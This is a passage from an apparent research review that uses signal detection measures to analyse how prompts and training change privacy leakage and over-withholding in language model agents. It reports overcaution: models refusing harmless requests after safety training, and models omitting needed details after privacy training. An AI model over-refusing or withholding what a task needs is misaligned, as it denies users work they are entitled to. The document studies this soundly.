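With reasoning on, Task-Necessary Minimality cut leaks by 11.6 points, the most of the three prompts. It did this by making the models more cautious. A change in threshold alone would have raised non-completion to 4.8%, and the actual rate was 5.8%. Context-Bounded Disclosure had nearly the same effect.

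The Law-and-Policy prompt reduced both errors, so d′ rose from 1.14 to 1.70 while c stayed the same. It is clearly the best of the three prompts by d′, but Qiao and colleagues rank it last when reasoning is on because they use the harmonic mean of completion and non-disclosure, which rewards a shift away from an extreme threshold. About half of the gain in d′ depends on non-completion falling from 2.1% to 1.0%, a small change given that people disagreed with nearly 10% of the automated judgements in a human audit of the benchmark. On a separate set of 500 tasks, with one model and reasoning off, Law-and-Policy raised d′ only from 1.47 to 1.61, an increase well within sampling error.

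The difference may come from the wording. An instruction to include only what is necessary specifies how much to share, while one about legal protection identifies which kinds of information are sensitive. But Gupta and Tanwisuth's explicit refusal prompts also named kinds of request, and they didn't improve discrimination. Testing this explanation would require varying only this feature of the instruction.

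Even without a privacy instruction, turning on reasoning cut the leak rate from 89.4% to 81.4% and left completion practically unchanged. But in 11% of cases, the sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning text and not in the final answer, so anyone who can read the reasoning sees more leaks than these rates include.

### Making the model check each detail

A more elaborate prompt can require the model to make privacy judgements before it writes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, developed one called PrivacyChecker after noticing a gap between what a model judged and what it did. With an ordinary privacy-enhanced prompt, the model classified the private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked, but leaked it in 33.1% of cases. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. (The 98.0% is less impressive than it looks. All 493 cases involved information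 that the model should protect, so a model that called everything sensitive would have scored 100%.)

PrivacyChecker works in two steps within a single prompt. The model first lists every information flow the task might involve, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. It then decides whether each flow is appropriate, gives a brief reason, and writes its message without the flows it rejected.

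Leak rates fell in all eight models tested, from 33.1% to 8.3% for GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Both parts of the procedure contributed. GPT-4o leaked in 11.4% of cases when it made the judgements without writing them out, and in 4.3% when it received a correct list of flows. Writing the judgements out mattered far more for a small model, Qwen3-14B without reasoning, which leaked in 15.9% of cases when it wrote them out and 30.6% when it did not.

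Helpfulness fell in every model, by between 0.03 and 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and the models whose leaks fell most also tended to lose the most helpfulness. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two reductions, calculated here, is .91. A change of threshold would produce this pattern, so the data can't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that privacy improved without a loss of usefulness.

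The study has no omission rate, so d′ and c can't be calculated. If GPT-4o originally withheld 10% of shareable items and PrivacyChecker changed only the model's threshold, it would now withhold about 37% of them. Whether that happened can't be determined from the drop in average helpfulness from 2.69 to 2.45. The improvement from supplying correct flows is a reason to expect some gain in discrimination, but confirming it would require a count of omitted details.

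The researchers also examined the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1. In 18, the model had judged an inappropriate flow to be acceptable. In 11, it had judged the flow correctly but disclosed the information anyway. Three leaks came from flows that the model never listed, and the other four had miscellaneous causes. A stricter instruction might prevent some of the 18 wrong judgements, but it is unclear how it would prevent the 11 leaks that followed correct ones.

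Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a related prompt that has the model work out which details the task needs before answering. The results for four small models look mostly like a trade-off between leakage and helpfulness. Mistral-7B's leak rate fell from 47.9% to 28.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17. Llama-3.1-8B became more helpful (1.05 to 1.29) but leaked more (18.2% to 21.3%). Only Qwen-2.5-7B improved on both measures.

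### Changing the character instead of the rule

Prompts can also give a model a personality. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations between two characters played by language models, one holding private information and the other asking for it. They gave some holders memories of trusting people and others memories of checking before they share, which is close to using memories to set a holder's criterion for sharing.

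The scenarios separate whether the situation requires the information from whether the person asking is entitled to it. Suppose a student is owed a refund, and the billing office needs a bank account number. The student should share the number with the billing office but not with a fellow student who asks for it, even though the refund still requires it.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no added personality, holders always gave the information to the rightful recipient and never disclosed it when the situation gave no reason to and the asker had no relevant role. They failed when there was a real need for the information but the wrong person asked for it. In the refund case, holders gave their account number to a fellow student under all three wordings of the billing requirement, including one that cited the academy's regulations.

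The holder's personality affected which kind of error it made. In a conversation about sharing weather data, a trusting holder volunteered a bank account number when the other person brought up possible future payments, while a sceptical one declined to discuss payments at all. Sceptical holders sometimes also refused people who were entitled to the information. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* reports more generally, in its abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that no change to the character's personality, its way of making decisions or the underlying model fixed both kinds of error, and that protection traded off against usefulness in every variant.

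That pattern is consistent with changes in criterion, although the study doesn't calculate c. The evidence is stronger for personality than for the choice of model, because all four models that played the characters shared the information in every conversation with a rightful recipient, so the comparison between models had no overcaution to reduce.

### Tracing a ROC curve from a model

An evaluator needs several points per prompt to tell whether the prompt moved a model along its ROC curve or onto a new one. The d′ values calculated so far in this section each come from only one point. Gupta and Tanwisuth plot ROC curves, but these don't help because they drew them from each model's average d′ instead of varying a threshold.

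The most direct way to obtain a real curve is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. The evaluator describes an item and its context, asks whether to withhold or share it, and records the log-odds:

L = log P("withhold") − log P("share")

The model's own answer is "withhold" whenever L is above 0. The evaluator can move that cut-off afterwards, without running the model again. Suppose that four protected items have log-odds of 3.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8, and four shareable ones have 0.9, −0.5, −1.6 and −2.7. Three cut-offs give three points:

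| Withhold if L is above | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| −1 | 4/4 | 2/4 |

Computing the AUC requires no cut-off. The protected item has the higher log-odds in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one protected and one shareable item, so the AUC is 13/16, or .81.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this method to study whether open-weight models can distinguish German texts written by people from texts written by AI. Two of his precautions would apply equally to studies of privacy. Models often favour the option that comes first, or last, in a question, so he asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the log-odds. He also set aside conditions in which the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability, since the model was then more likely to write something else.

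Log-odds are especially useful when a model nearly always gives the same answer. In 23 of 36 conditions, Laubrock's models gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. Hit and false-alarm rates then provide little information, but log-odds can still be used to rank the texts.

Confidence ratings can be used instead when the probabilities aren't available, as with some commercial models. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether chat messages were written by AI and how confident they were. None identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated AI-written messages from the others with an AUC between .69 and .90, depending on the prompt. Its main problem was an extreme criterion, although its yes-or-no answers alone would have suggested that it could barely recognise AI text.

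Both methods measure a model's judgement about an item, which may differ from what it writes in an email. An evaluator can trace a curve from actual messages by using graded prompts, from "include anything that might help" to "include only what the recipient cannot do without", and measuring both error rates under each. The evaluator can also vary a stated base rate, such as by telling the model that 20%, 50% or 80% of the details in its files are confidential. A higher share should make the model withhold more readily, without making any particular detail easier to classify.

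### Whether the threshold moves alone

Points from different prompts lie on one ROC curve only if the prompts do not change discrimination. Laubrock tested this assumption by telling the models that the base rate of AI-generated texts was either 20% or 80%, then comparing their answers in 72 combinations of model, training stage, type of text and answer order.

Laubrock reports that the criterion, c, changed by an average of 1.19 and d′ by 0.14, ignoring the direction of the change. In 24 of the 72 comparisons, c couldn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer in both conditions. In the other 48, it always moved in the expected direction. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but the 95% interval excluded zero in 28 comparisons, far more than chance would produce. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied properly throughout, c shifted reliably in all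 14 and d′ in 3.

Reversing the order of the two answer options, which ought to be irrelevant, changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. The assumption therefore holds approximately. Stated base rates and answer order act mainly on the threshold, but a shift of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ can come from the wording alone. (Most of these models were close to chance at recognising AI text, so the figures may differ for privacy, where d′ is higher.)

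Stating a base rate in the prompt doesn't set a model's threshold predictably. When the stated rate rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer should add ln(.8/.2) − ln(.2/.8) = ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of every text. The average shift per model ranged from 0.18 to 10.93, and most post-trained models shifted by more than 2.77. An evaluator who uses this method therefore has to measure the threshold that each prompt produces.

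Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is a worse tool for the purpose. Cacioli had three models answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion steadily, but it also increased AUC by .071 to .146. This contradicted his preregistered prediction that temperature would work like a change of payoffs in an experiment with people, which moves the criterion without changing discrimination.

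One model's accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6% over the same temperature range, so the models hadn't become more knowledgeable. Temperature changes both the answer a model gives and the probability of that answer, so each setting in effect creates a new set of items to classify. The same would happen with emails, because a higher temperature changes the message.

Cacioli also tried liberal and conservative system prompts in a smaller exploratory test. The conservative prompt moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. It made two of the models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions and seems to have disrupted their answers instead of adjusting their caution. A prompt meant to change only the threshold can therefore reduce discrimination, and an evaluator who assumed that discrimination stayed constant would treat points from different ROC curves as points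 on the same curve.

His measured curves also show how much the assumption of equal spread could matter for privacy prompts. The slopes of the z-transformed curves ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. If the same slopes applied to privacy, the privacy prompt would have raised Claude Opus 4.7's d_a by 0.12 to 0.25, instead of the 0.07 that d′ suggests, and GPT-5.5's by about 0.4. With a slope of 1.25, Opus would have gained almost nothing. The finding that Opus only became more cautious therefore depends on the slope for privacy, which is unknown. Measuring the log-odds of the same items under both prompts would show whether Opus stayed on the same curve.

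## What privacy training changes

A privacy prompt affects one conversation. Training changes the model itself by making some responses more probable and others less, so the outcome depends on which responses the training signal favours. A model can satisfy a signal that only penalises leaks by writing less. If the signal also counts the details that the task needs, silence no longer pays. (Studies of privacy training publish error rates, so the values of d′ and c below are calculations made here from those rates.)

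### What a reward pays for

If the scoring rule in reinforcement learning only subtracts points for disclosed secrets, no response can beat a blank message.

Some rewards also add points for the details that the task needs. On average, such a reward is

R = α(1 − FA) − γ(1 − H)

where α is the weight on needed information and γ is the weight on leaks. With both weights at 1, this is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

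Suppose that discrimination stays fixed and only the threshold moves. The reward peaks where the gain from sharing slightly more needed information equals the cost of the extra leaks. Under the equal-variance model, this happens at

c = ln(α/γ) / d′

With equal weights, the best criterion is therefore 0, and the reward there is 2Φ(d′/2) − 1, which is .38 for a d′ of 1 and .68 for a d′ of 2. A model with a d′ of 1 that starts out sharing too readily, at c = 1, has a reward of .24. It can reach .38 by becoming more cautious. Caution beyond that point would lower the reward, so any further gain has to come from better discrimination. If α is 0, nothing stops the criterion from falling, and the best policy is to withhold everything.

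### CI-RL

The best-known reward of this kind is the one used in CI-RL (contextual integrity reinforcement learning). *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes it in full.

GPT-4 wrote the training data in three stages. Each example began as a combination of a medium (email or chat), one of ten domains, such as healthcare or finance, and a transmission principle. GPT-4 expanded this into a task with a sender, a recipient, and lists of required and restricted kinds of information, then filled in names, values and past conversations. Of the 729 resulting examples, 590 were for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for testing.

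In one example, Sophia Morgan wants to book a restaurant table for a private event. The manager needs her name, the date and the number of guests, but her records also contain a bank reference for a loan payment and notes about her diabetes. Each item has a short keyword, and a program calculates the reward by searching the message for these keywords. A message containing all three required keywords and one of the two restricted ones would score 1 − ½. Before writing the message, the model must reason about whether each item is appropriate to share, and it scores −1 if it breaks this format.

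The table shows the results on CI-RL's own test. The first two columns give the percentage of responses that withheld every restricted keyword and the percentage that included every required one, before and after training.

| Model | Withheld all restricted | Included all required | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5% → 59.4% | 35.9% → 43.7% | −0.68 → 0.08 | −0.02 → −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% → 57.8% | 53.1% → 51.6% | −0.41 → 0.24 | 0.28 → −0.08 |
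| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 0.24 → 1.12 | 0.20 → −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 0.49 → 1.14 | 0.20 → −0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 0.16 → 2.18 | 0.37 → −0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% → 79.7% | 64.3% → 79.7% | 0.67 → 1.66 | 0.03 → 0.00 |

All six models became more cautious, but their discrimination also improved. Qwen2.5-14B omitted something in 36% of its responses after training, compared with about 61% if only its threshold had moved. A single model's gain in d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any one result. Mistral's very large gain calls for some caution. Most of the percentages are consistent with 64 responses, but those for the untrained Mistral and Llama models fit totals of 49 and 42. If the missing responses were dropped because they broke the required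 format, the before and after figures cover different sets of tasks.

The dissertation also varied the reward weights for Qwen2.5-7B. As the ratio of α to γ fell from 4 to ¼, c fell steadily from 0.00 to −0.23, while d′ moved between 1.12 and 1.50 with no clear trend. The formula also predicts a fall in c, but its optimum falls much further (from about 1.1 to −1.1 at a d′ of 1.3). Developers can apparently use the weights to adjust how cautious a model becomes, but not how well it discriminates.

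Measuring these gains by keyword can miscount both leaks and omissions. The keyword for Sophia's medical notes is "Diabetes_Management_DrLee", so a message telling the restaurant manager that she has diabetes would count as withholding them. The keyword for the date is "May_Gala_25", so a message that gives the date as 25 May would count as omitting it. Tamber and colleagues found more errors of this sort in the dataset. In 28 of the 729 examples, the same value was both required and restricted, and in 9 more, a value on one list contained a value on the other. With keyword matching, a model could earn part of its reward by paraphrasing secrets and copying needed details word for word, and CI-RL's own test would miss this for the same reason the reward does.

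Tests that don't use these keywords also show improvement. On the ConfAIde meetings, where a summary has to leave out a secret and pass on an announcement, the trained Qwen2.5-7B leaked the secret in 30% of cases, down from 80%, while its omissions of the announcement rose only from 10% to 15%. d′ rose from 0.44 to 1.56, and c fell from 1.06 to 0.26. Changing the threshold alone to cut leaks by the same amount would have raised omissions to more than half. There are only 20 transcripts, though, so the gain in d′ is less than two standard errors.

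On PrivacyLens, the benchmark of 493 cases in which an agent has something to protect, the same model's leak rate fell from 50.3% to 33.7%. Its average helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.99 to 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 3. Instructing the model to reason about each item, without training, had reduced leaks only to 44.8%. PrivacyLens doesn't measure how often a model omits information it should share, so the size of any gain in discrimination is unknown. If the model originally omitted 10% of what it should share, a stricter threshold alone could explain the drop in leaks while raising omissions to about 20%, and an average helpfulness score might not reflect the increase.

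### Separate teachers for sharing and withholding

A single reward gives the model one number for the whole message, without indicating which detail earned or lost the points. *It Takes Two* proposes a method called SelfCI that gives more specific guidance. The model receives the correct label for each item in a training example and writes an explanation of why the item should or shouldn't be shared. A copy of the model that reads the explanations for sharing becomes one teacher, and a copy that reads the explanations for withholding becomes another. The student reads neither set. For each word the student writes, training moves its probabilities closer to those of both teachers by reducing

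λ · KL(student ‖ sharing teacher) + (1 − λ) · KL(student ‖ withholding teacher)

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The ideal student gives each word a probability proportional to the product of the two teachers' probabilities, weighted by λ. A word that either teacher considers very unlikely is therefore unlikely for the student too.

The weight λ has the same role as the ratio of α to γ. At λ = 0 the student learns only from the withholding teacher and omits too much, while at λ = 1 it learns only from the sharing teacher and leaks too much. The default of 0.5 gave the best balance. The researchers also tried training the model directly to respond as if the protected information were absent. This reduced leaks, but the model also moved partway towards the blank message and left out much more of what it should have shared.

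*It Takes Two* trained seven models with both CI-RL and SelfCI and tested them on CI-RL's test set, with five responses to each prompt:

| Model | d′: untrained | CI-RL | SelfCI | c: untrained | CI-RL | SelfCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 0.43 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 1.75 | 1.81 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.49 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.58 |
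| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.41 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.12 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.21 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.43 | 0.56 | 0.34 | −0.21 |

CI-RL clearly improved discrimination in three models and did little for it in the other four. Qwen3-4B is almost a textbook case of a change in bias. After CI-RL, it withheld all restricted keywords in 41.1% of responses instead of 32.9%, but its d′ stayed the same. A reward that counts both errors makes it possible for a model to gain by discriminating better, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will find out how. (All the methods in this comparison trained only a small set of added weights, which may have held CI-RL back.)

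SelfCI raised d′ by at least 0.65 in every model and usually made the model more cautious too. The explanations that the model writes seem to matter in some cases. Qwen3-4B had a d′ of 1.43 when its teachers received these explanations and 0.95 when they received only lists of keywords. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, d′ was almost the same with explanations (1.41) as with keywords (1.47), but the keywords produced a more cautious model.

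CI-RL also had a smaller effect on PrivacyLens in this study. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's leak rate from 46.9% to 40.0% and its helpfulness from 2.45 to 2.31. On *CIMemories*, SelfCI kept the share of attributes that Qwen3-4B-Instruct ever leaked below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model and 21% for CI-RL. This is strong protection, but there is no accompanying omission rate.

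### Three rewards on the same models

Tamber and colleagues provide the most informative comparison, because they trained the same three small models with three different rewards and measured both leaks and omissions on the 200 *PrivacyAlign* test scenarios. The rewards were:

- CI-RL's keyword reward, with CI-RL's own training data.
- A trained reward model, which learned from the human annotations to predict which of two responses people would prefer and whether each one leaks.
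- An annotation-conditioned reward, in which a judge compares new responses while reading what people wrote about two older responses to the same task.

The judge in the annotation-conditioned reward is the same model before privacy training. The annotations tell it what people considered sensitive and what they considered necessary in each scenario. Training on its judgments without the annotations made the models worse.

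The trained reward model predicts human preferences well. The version based on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B matched the human verdict on 83.0% of pairs in the test set. But Tamber and colleagues left omission labels out of its training because they were too rare. Annotators marked omissions in only 16.7% of their judgements and leaks in 57.6%. So the reward model could learn about omissions only indirectly, from the overall preferences.

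These are the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B with the standard prompt:

| Training | Leaks | Omits | Clean | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% | 0.01 | −0.30 |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% | 0.27 | −0.45 |
| Annotation-conditioned reward | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 0.53 | −0.30 |

The trained reward model and the annotation-conditioned reward both halved leaks, but they affected omissions differently. The model trained with the reward model omits something in 62.4% of its responses, more than before training, while the one trained with the annotation-conditioned reward omits slightly less than before. Their d′ values are 0.27 and 0.53, respectively.

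CI-RL and the annotation-conditioned reward produced models with the same criterion, −0.30, so the two models are equally cautious. The model trained with the annotation-conditioned reward has fewer leaks and fewer omissions entirely because it discriminates better between information to share and information to withhold, with a d′ about three standard errors higher.

The gap between the trained reward model and the annotation-conditioned reward is smaller, about 1.4 standard errors, so this table alone can't establish that the gap is real. A second run with the privacy-enhanced prompt adds support for it. The leak rates were again almost the same (18.1% and 17.8%), but the omission rates were 69.9% and 55.5%, and d′ was 0.39 and 0.79.

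The untrained model's d′ is below zero because the test scores whole responses rather than individual items. Suppose every message involves five protected items and five shareable ones, and a model withholds 85% of the protected items and 14% of the shareable ones. Its d′ per item is a respectable 2.12. But if each decision is independent, the chance of withholding all five protected items is .85⁵, or 44%, and the chance of including all five shareable items is .86⁵, or 47%. The model would leak in 56% of its messages and omit something in 53%, almost exactly Nemotron's rates, and its d′ per response would be −0.22.

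Applying the same conversion to all four rows of the table gives per-item values of 2.10, 2.27, 2.45 and 2.62. These values show that the ranking of the four versions need not depend on the counting method. They are not estimates of how well Nemotron discriminates, because real messages contain varying numbers of items and the decisions are not independent.

### The same rewards on two Qwen models

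The results for the other two models, again with the standard prompt, are less tidy:

| Training | Qwen3-4B: leaks / omits | d′ | c | Qwen3-8B: leaks / omits | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% / 49.4% | −0.32 | 0.17 | 74.6% / 41.2% | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| CI-RL | 45.2% / 54.4% | 0.01 | −0.12 | 42.9% / 54.2% | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| Trained reward model | 35.1% / 60.1% | 0.13 | −0.32 | 46.8% / 59.3% | −0.15 | −0.16 |
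| Annotation-conditioned reward | 40.8% / 51.9% | 0.19 | −0.14 | 41.2% / 48.8% | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The annotation-conditioned reward has the highest d′ for both models, and its criterion is again close to CI-RL's. Its d′ exceeds CI-RL's by only 0.18 for each Qwen model, about one standard error, but the average difference over the three models is 0.29, nearly three standard errors.

Ranking by leak rate would have led to a different choice of reward for Qwen3-4B. The trained reward model has the lowest leak rate there, by almost 6 points, but its d′ is no higher than that of the annotation-conditioned reward. It achieved that leak rate by omitting something in 60.1% of responses. For Qwen3-8B, the trained reward model did worse than CI-RL on both errors.

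Omissions rose under CI-RL in all three models even though its reward penalizes them. CI-RL's training examples are short lists of labelled attributes, from which the model has to pick the right keywords. The *PrivacyAlign* scenarios involve long tool outputs, where a needed detail can be buried in an email thread. Learning to withhold may carry over to these scenarios more easily than learning to find the right details. This comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the data, though, because the CI-RL models were trained on different scenarios from the others.

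Training with both annotation-based rewards also included the penalty on messages shorter than half the average length of the two older responses. The penalty grows linearly to 4 points for an almost empty message, so if the minimum is 60 words, a 30-word message loses 2 points. The reward itself only runs from −2 to +2, so a nearly empty message that beat every competitor would still score about −2, the lowest score possible before the penalty.

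Even with this penalty, the models trained with the reward model omitted something in about 60% of their responses, because a word count can't detect a missing detail.

The test may favour the annotation-conditioned reward, because the judges that scored the test also read human annotations of older responses. The judges were different and much stronger models, and the test scenarios were new, but the reward and the test use a similar standard for a good response. Tamber and colleagues scored *CIMemories* without those annotations, so its results are a useful check. For Nemotron, violations fell from 33.4% to 25.4% while completeness rose from 32.6% to 35.6%. Both measures also improved for the two Qwen models. A shift in threshold cannot improve both measures at once. With each item counted separately, d′ rose from −0.02 to 0.29 for Nemotron, from −0.17 to 0.05 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.07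 to 0.27 for Qwen3-8B.

Those gains are real, but even after training, the three models barely distinguish between what *CIMemories* labels as private and what it labels as necessary. Some labels are debatable, which would lower d′ for any model. For example, one label that Tamber and colleagues regenerated marks a past violation involving medication records as necessary for a job applicant to disclose to a potential employer.

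### TOP-Align and the trouble with a combined score

Qiao and colleagues trained a model for the harder case in which the secret has to be inferred from several sources. Their method, TOP-Align, combines supervised fine-tuning on example responses with preference training on pairs of better and worse ones. They tested it on 500 held-out tasks using the *H-score*, the harmonic mean of the completion rate and the share of responses that don't leak. TOP-Align raised the H-score by 16.2 points, while privacy prompts raised it by an average of 5.0 points.

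The H-score can rise when a model only moves away from an extreme threshold, so the gain from training, though more than three times as large as that from prompting, may not mean that training does something prompts can't. The six agents in the main benchmark completed 98.0% of tasks on average and leaked in 88.6%, for an H-score of 20.4. If an incomplete task counts as a false alarm, these rates give a d′ of 0.85 and a criterion far on the side of sharing. If a model with these rates became more cautious while its d′ stayed the same, so that it completed 94.5% of tasks and leaked in 77%, its H-score would rise by about 16 points. With a neutral criterion (c = 0), its H-score would reach 66.

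The completion and leakage rates are more useful than the score. If leaks fell while completion stayed the same or rose, a threshold shift could not be the cause.

### When harmless training erodes privacy

Training can also unintentionally make a model leak more. *Privacy Collapse* reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned copies of the same models on two versions of 3,000 office tasks. In one version, the assistant looked through the user's emails and files whenever they seemed relevant, while in the other it asked permission first. Both assistants solved the tasks equally well, and neither version contained a privacy violation.

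Accuracy on PrivacyLens then fell by an average of 70.2% from its original level in the models that had learned to act without asking. For GPT-4o-mini it fell by 98.1%. The models that had learned to ask lost less than 1.5%. On CIMemories, the proactive models lost about 15%.

Ordinary datasets had smaller effects of the same kind. GPT-4o-mini lost 24.3% after training on empathetic conversations, 17.1% after customer support conversations and 20.2% after code that prints its internal variables for debugging. School mathematics problems made almost no difference. In the models trained on empathetic and support conversations, scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2% and general knowledge scores stayed stable or improved, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the losses.

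The researchers conclude that the models lose their ability to reason about privacy norms. The accuracy figures don't establish this. Withholding is the right answer in every PrivacyLens scenario, so accuracy is only a hit rate. The *CIMemories* score in this study has the same limitation, since it counts only whether a response preserved privacy.

Testing a few shareable items would show whether fine-tuning moved only the threshold or also changed d′, the model's ability to tell protected items from shareable ones. Suppose that a model withholds 90% of protected items and 10% of shareable ones, and that fine-tuning reduces the first rate to 27%, a relative drop of 70%. If only the threshold moved, the model should now withhold fewer than 0.1% of shareable items. If it still withheld 5% of them, d′ would have fallen from 2.56 to 1.03.

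A change in threshold is plausible because the training data directly taught one group of models to use whatever information was available and the other to hold back until the user agreed, which is close to an instruction about how readily to share. The researchers also trained models to be proactive only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. These models leaked when the trigger was present but otherwise protected privacy normally, so the training had not removed their ability to withhold information. The study's evidence for deeper damage comes from the models' internal activations, not from their answers.

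Adjusting the training data reduced the loss. Removing the 10% of empathetic conversations that the analysis marked as most damaging cut GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the proactive examples with cautious ones reduced its loss from 98.1% to 65%. Putting up to 256 examples of proactive behaviour in the prompt, without any training, had no significant effect.

### How models learn overcaution

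The best evidence on how training produces overcaution comes from safety refusals, where a model trained to reject harmful requests also rejects harmless ones. Two studies from 2026 attribute this to the similarity between harmful and harmless requests, but neither tested privacy.

Harmful requests also contain harmless language, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call *refusal triggers* in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. For example, "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" contains a request for help and a mention of making a video, which are both harmless. Training pairs the whole sentence with a refusal, without marking which part is harmful.

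In a test of this idea, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from training requests and kept everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. Mixing ordinary harmless requests into the training data lowered the refusal rate only to 71.4%. Rewording the cleaned-up requests to be less like the originals lowered it further, to 45.4% for the loosest versions.

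The remedy was to train on 248 examples that paired the triggers with helpful answers, which worked far better than training on about 22,000 ordinary examples. The table averages the Llama model's results over the study's three sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones. Here a harmful request is the signal and a refusal is the "yes" response.

| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
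|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Refusals plus ordinary requests | 99.5% | 89.6% | 1.35 | −1.93 |
| Refusals plus cleaned-up requests | 95.6% | 28.5% | 2.28 | −0.57 |

Judged only by harmful requests, training with ordinary examples looks best. In fact it mostly taught the model to refuse. The cleaned-up requests let through a few more harmful ones but produced a model that was much better at telling them apart. (Averages over such different sets of requests make these values rough. With the ordinary examples, the model even refused 96% of school mathematics problems.)

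 Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found that refusals of truly harmful requests and of merely alarming ones, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company, rose together during training. Their explanation comes from the mathematics of training. When a model learns to give response *y* to request *x*, the probability that it gives *y* to another request *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to how similar the model's internal processing makes the two:

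ΔP(*y* | *x*′) ∝ K(*x*′, *x*)

K measures how much adjusting the weights for one request changes the answer to another. It was high between harmful and alarming requests throughout training, so training the model to refuse harmful requests also trained it to refuse alarming ones. In signal detection terms, both distributions moved up the scale while the threshold stayed fixed.

Lu and colleagues therefore added a stage before the safety training. It uses 500 harmful requests and 250 alarming but harmless ones to push the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, without teaching the model to refuse. Models that then went through ordinary safety training refused fewer harmless requests and kept most of their protection against harmful ones.

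The same thing could easily happen in privacy training. If diagnoses are nearly always protected in the training data, a model can learn to withhold them even from the cardiologist. Wrong labels would have a similar effect. Tamber and colleagues describe a PrivacyLens case in which a user asks an assistant to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The benchmark labels her available dates, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history as sensitive. PrivAct, another preference-training method, takes its training signal from these labels, so it can reward a model for withholding what the user asked it to send.

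If the findings on refusals also hold for privacy, the most useful additions to privacy training data would be pairs of nearly identical examples, such as sharing a diagnosis with a manager and sharing the same diagnosis with a cardiologist. A model that learned to keep all diagnoses secret would get the cardiologist example wrong.

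## What models represent about privacy and what they act on

A model that sends a diagnosis to the wrong person may have no internal information that the disclosure is inappropriate, or it may have that information and fail to act on it. The message alone doesn't show which happened. More training examples might help in the first case, while a different threshold may be enough in the second. Researchers can look for the cause in the model's internal activations and in the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers.

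### Three causes of the same errors

Suppose an assistant names the atrial fibrillation in emails to both the manager and the cardiologist. The model may lack the relevant knowledge, with nothing in its activations to mark one email as inappropriate. Its activations may contain the distinction, but the *readout*, the step that turns them into an answer, ignores it or applies it in reverse. Or the model may lean further towards withholding the diagnosis from the manager than from the cardiologist, but not cross its threshold for withholding in either case.

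A *probe* tests for the knowledge. A researcher records the activations while the model reads many labelled cases, trains a simple classifier on them, and tests the classifier on cases it hasn't seen. The model's answer log-odds test the readout. For a one-word answer, they are a weighted sum of activations:

L = u · h

Here h is the list of activations in the final layer, and u is the difference between the model's output weights for "withhold" and "share". A linear probe computes a similar sum, w · h + b, but the researcher chooses w and b to separate the labelled cases as well as possible. The model has to use its own u and a cut-off of 0.

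Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use the two measurements to separate the causes:

| Cause | AUC of the probe | AUC of the log-odds | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | near .5 | near .5 | new information or training |
| Faulty readout | high | near .5, or below it | changing how the model uses its activations |
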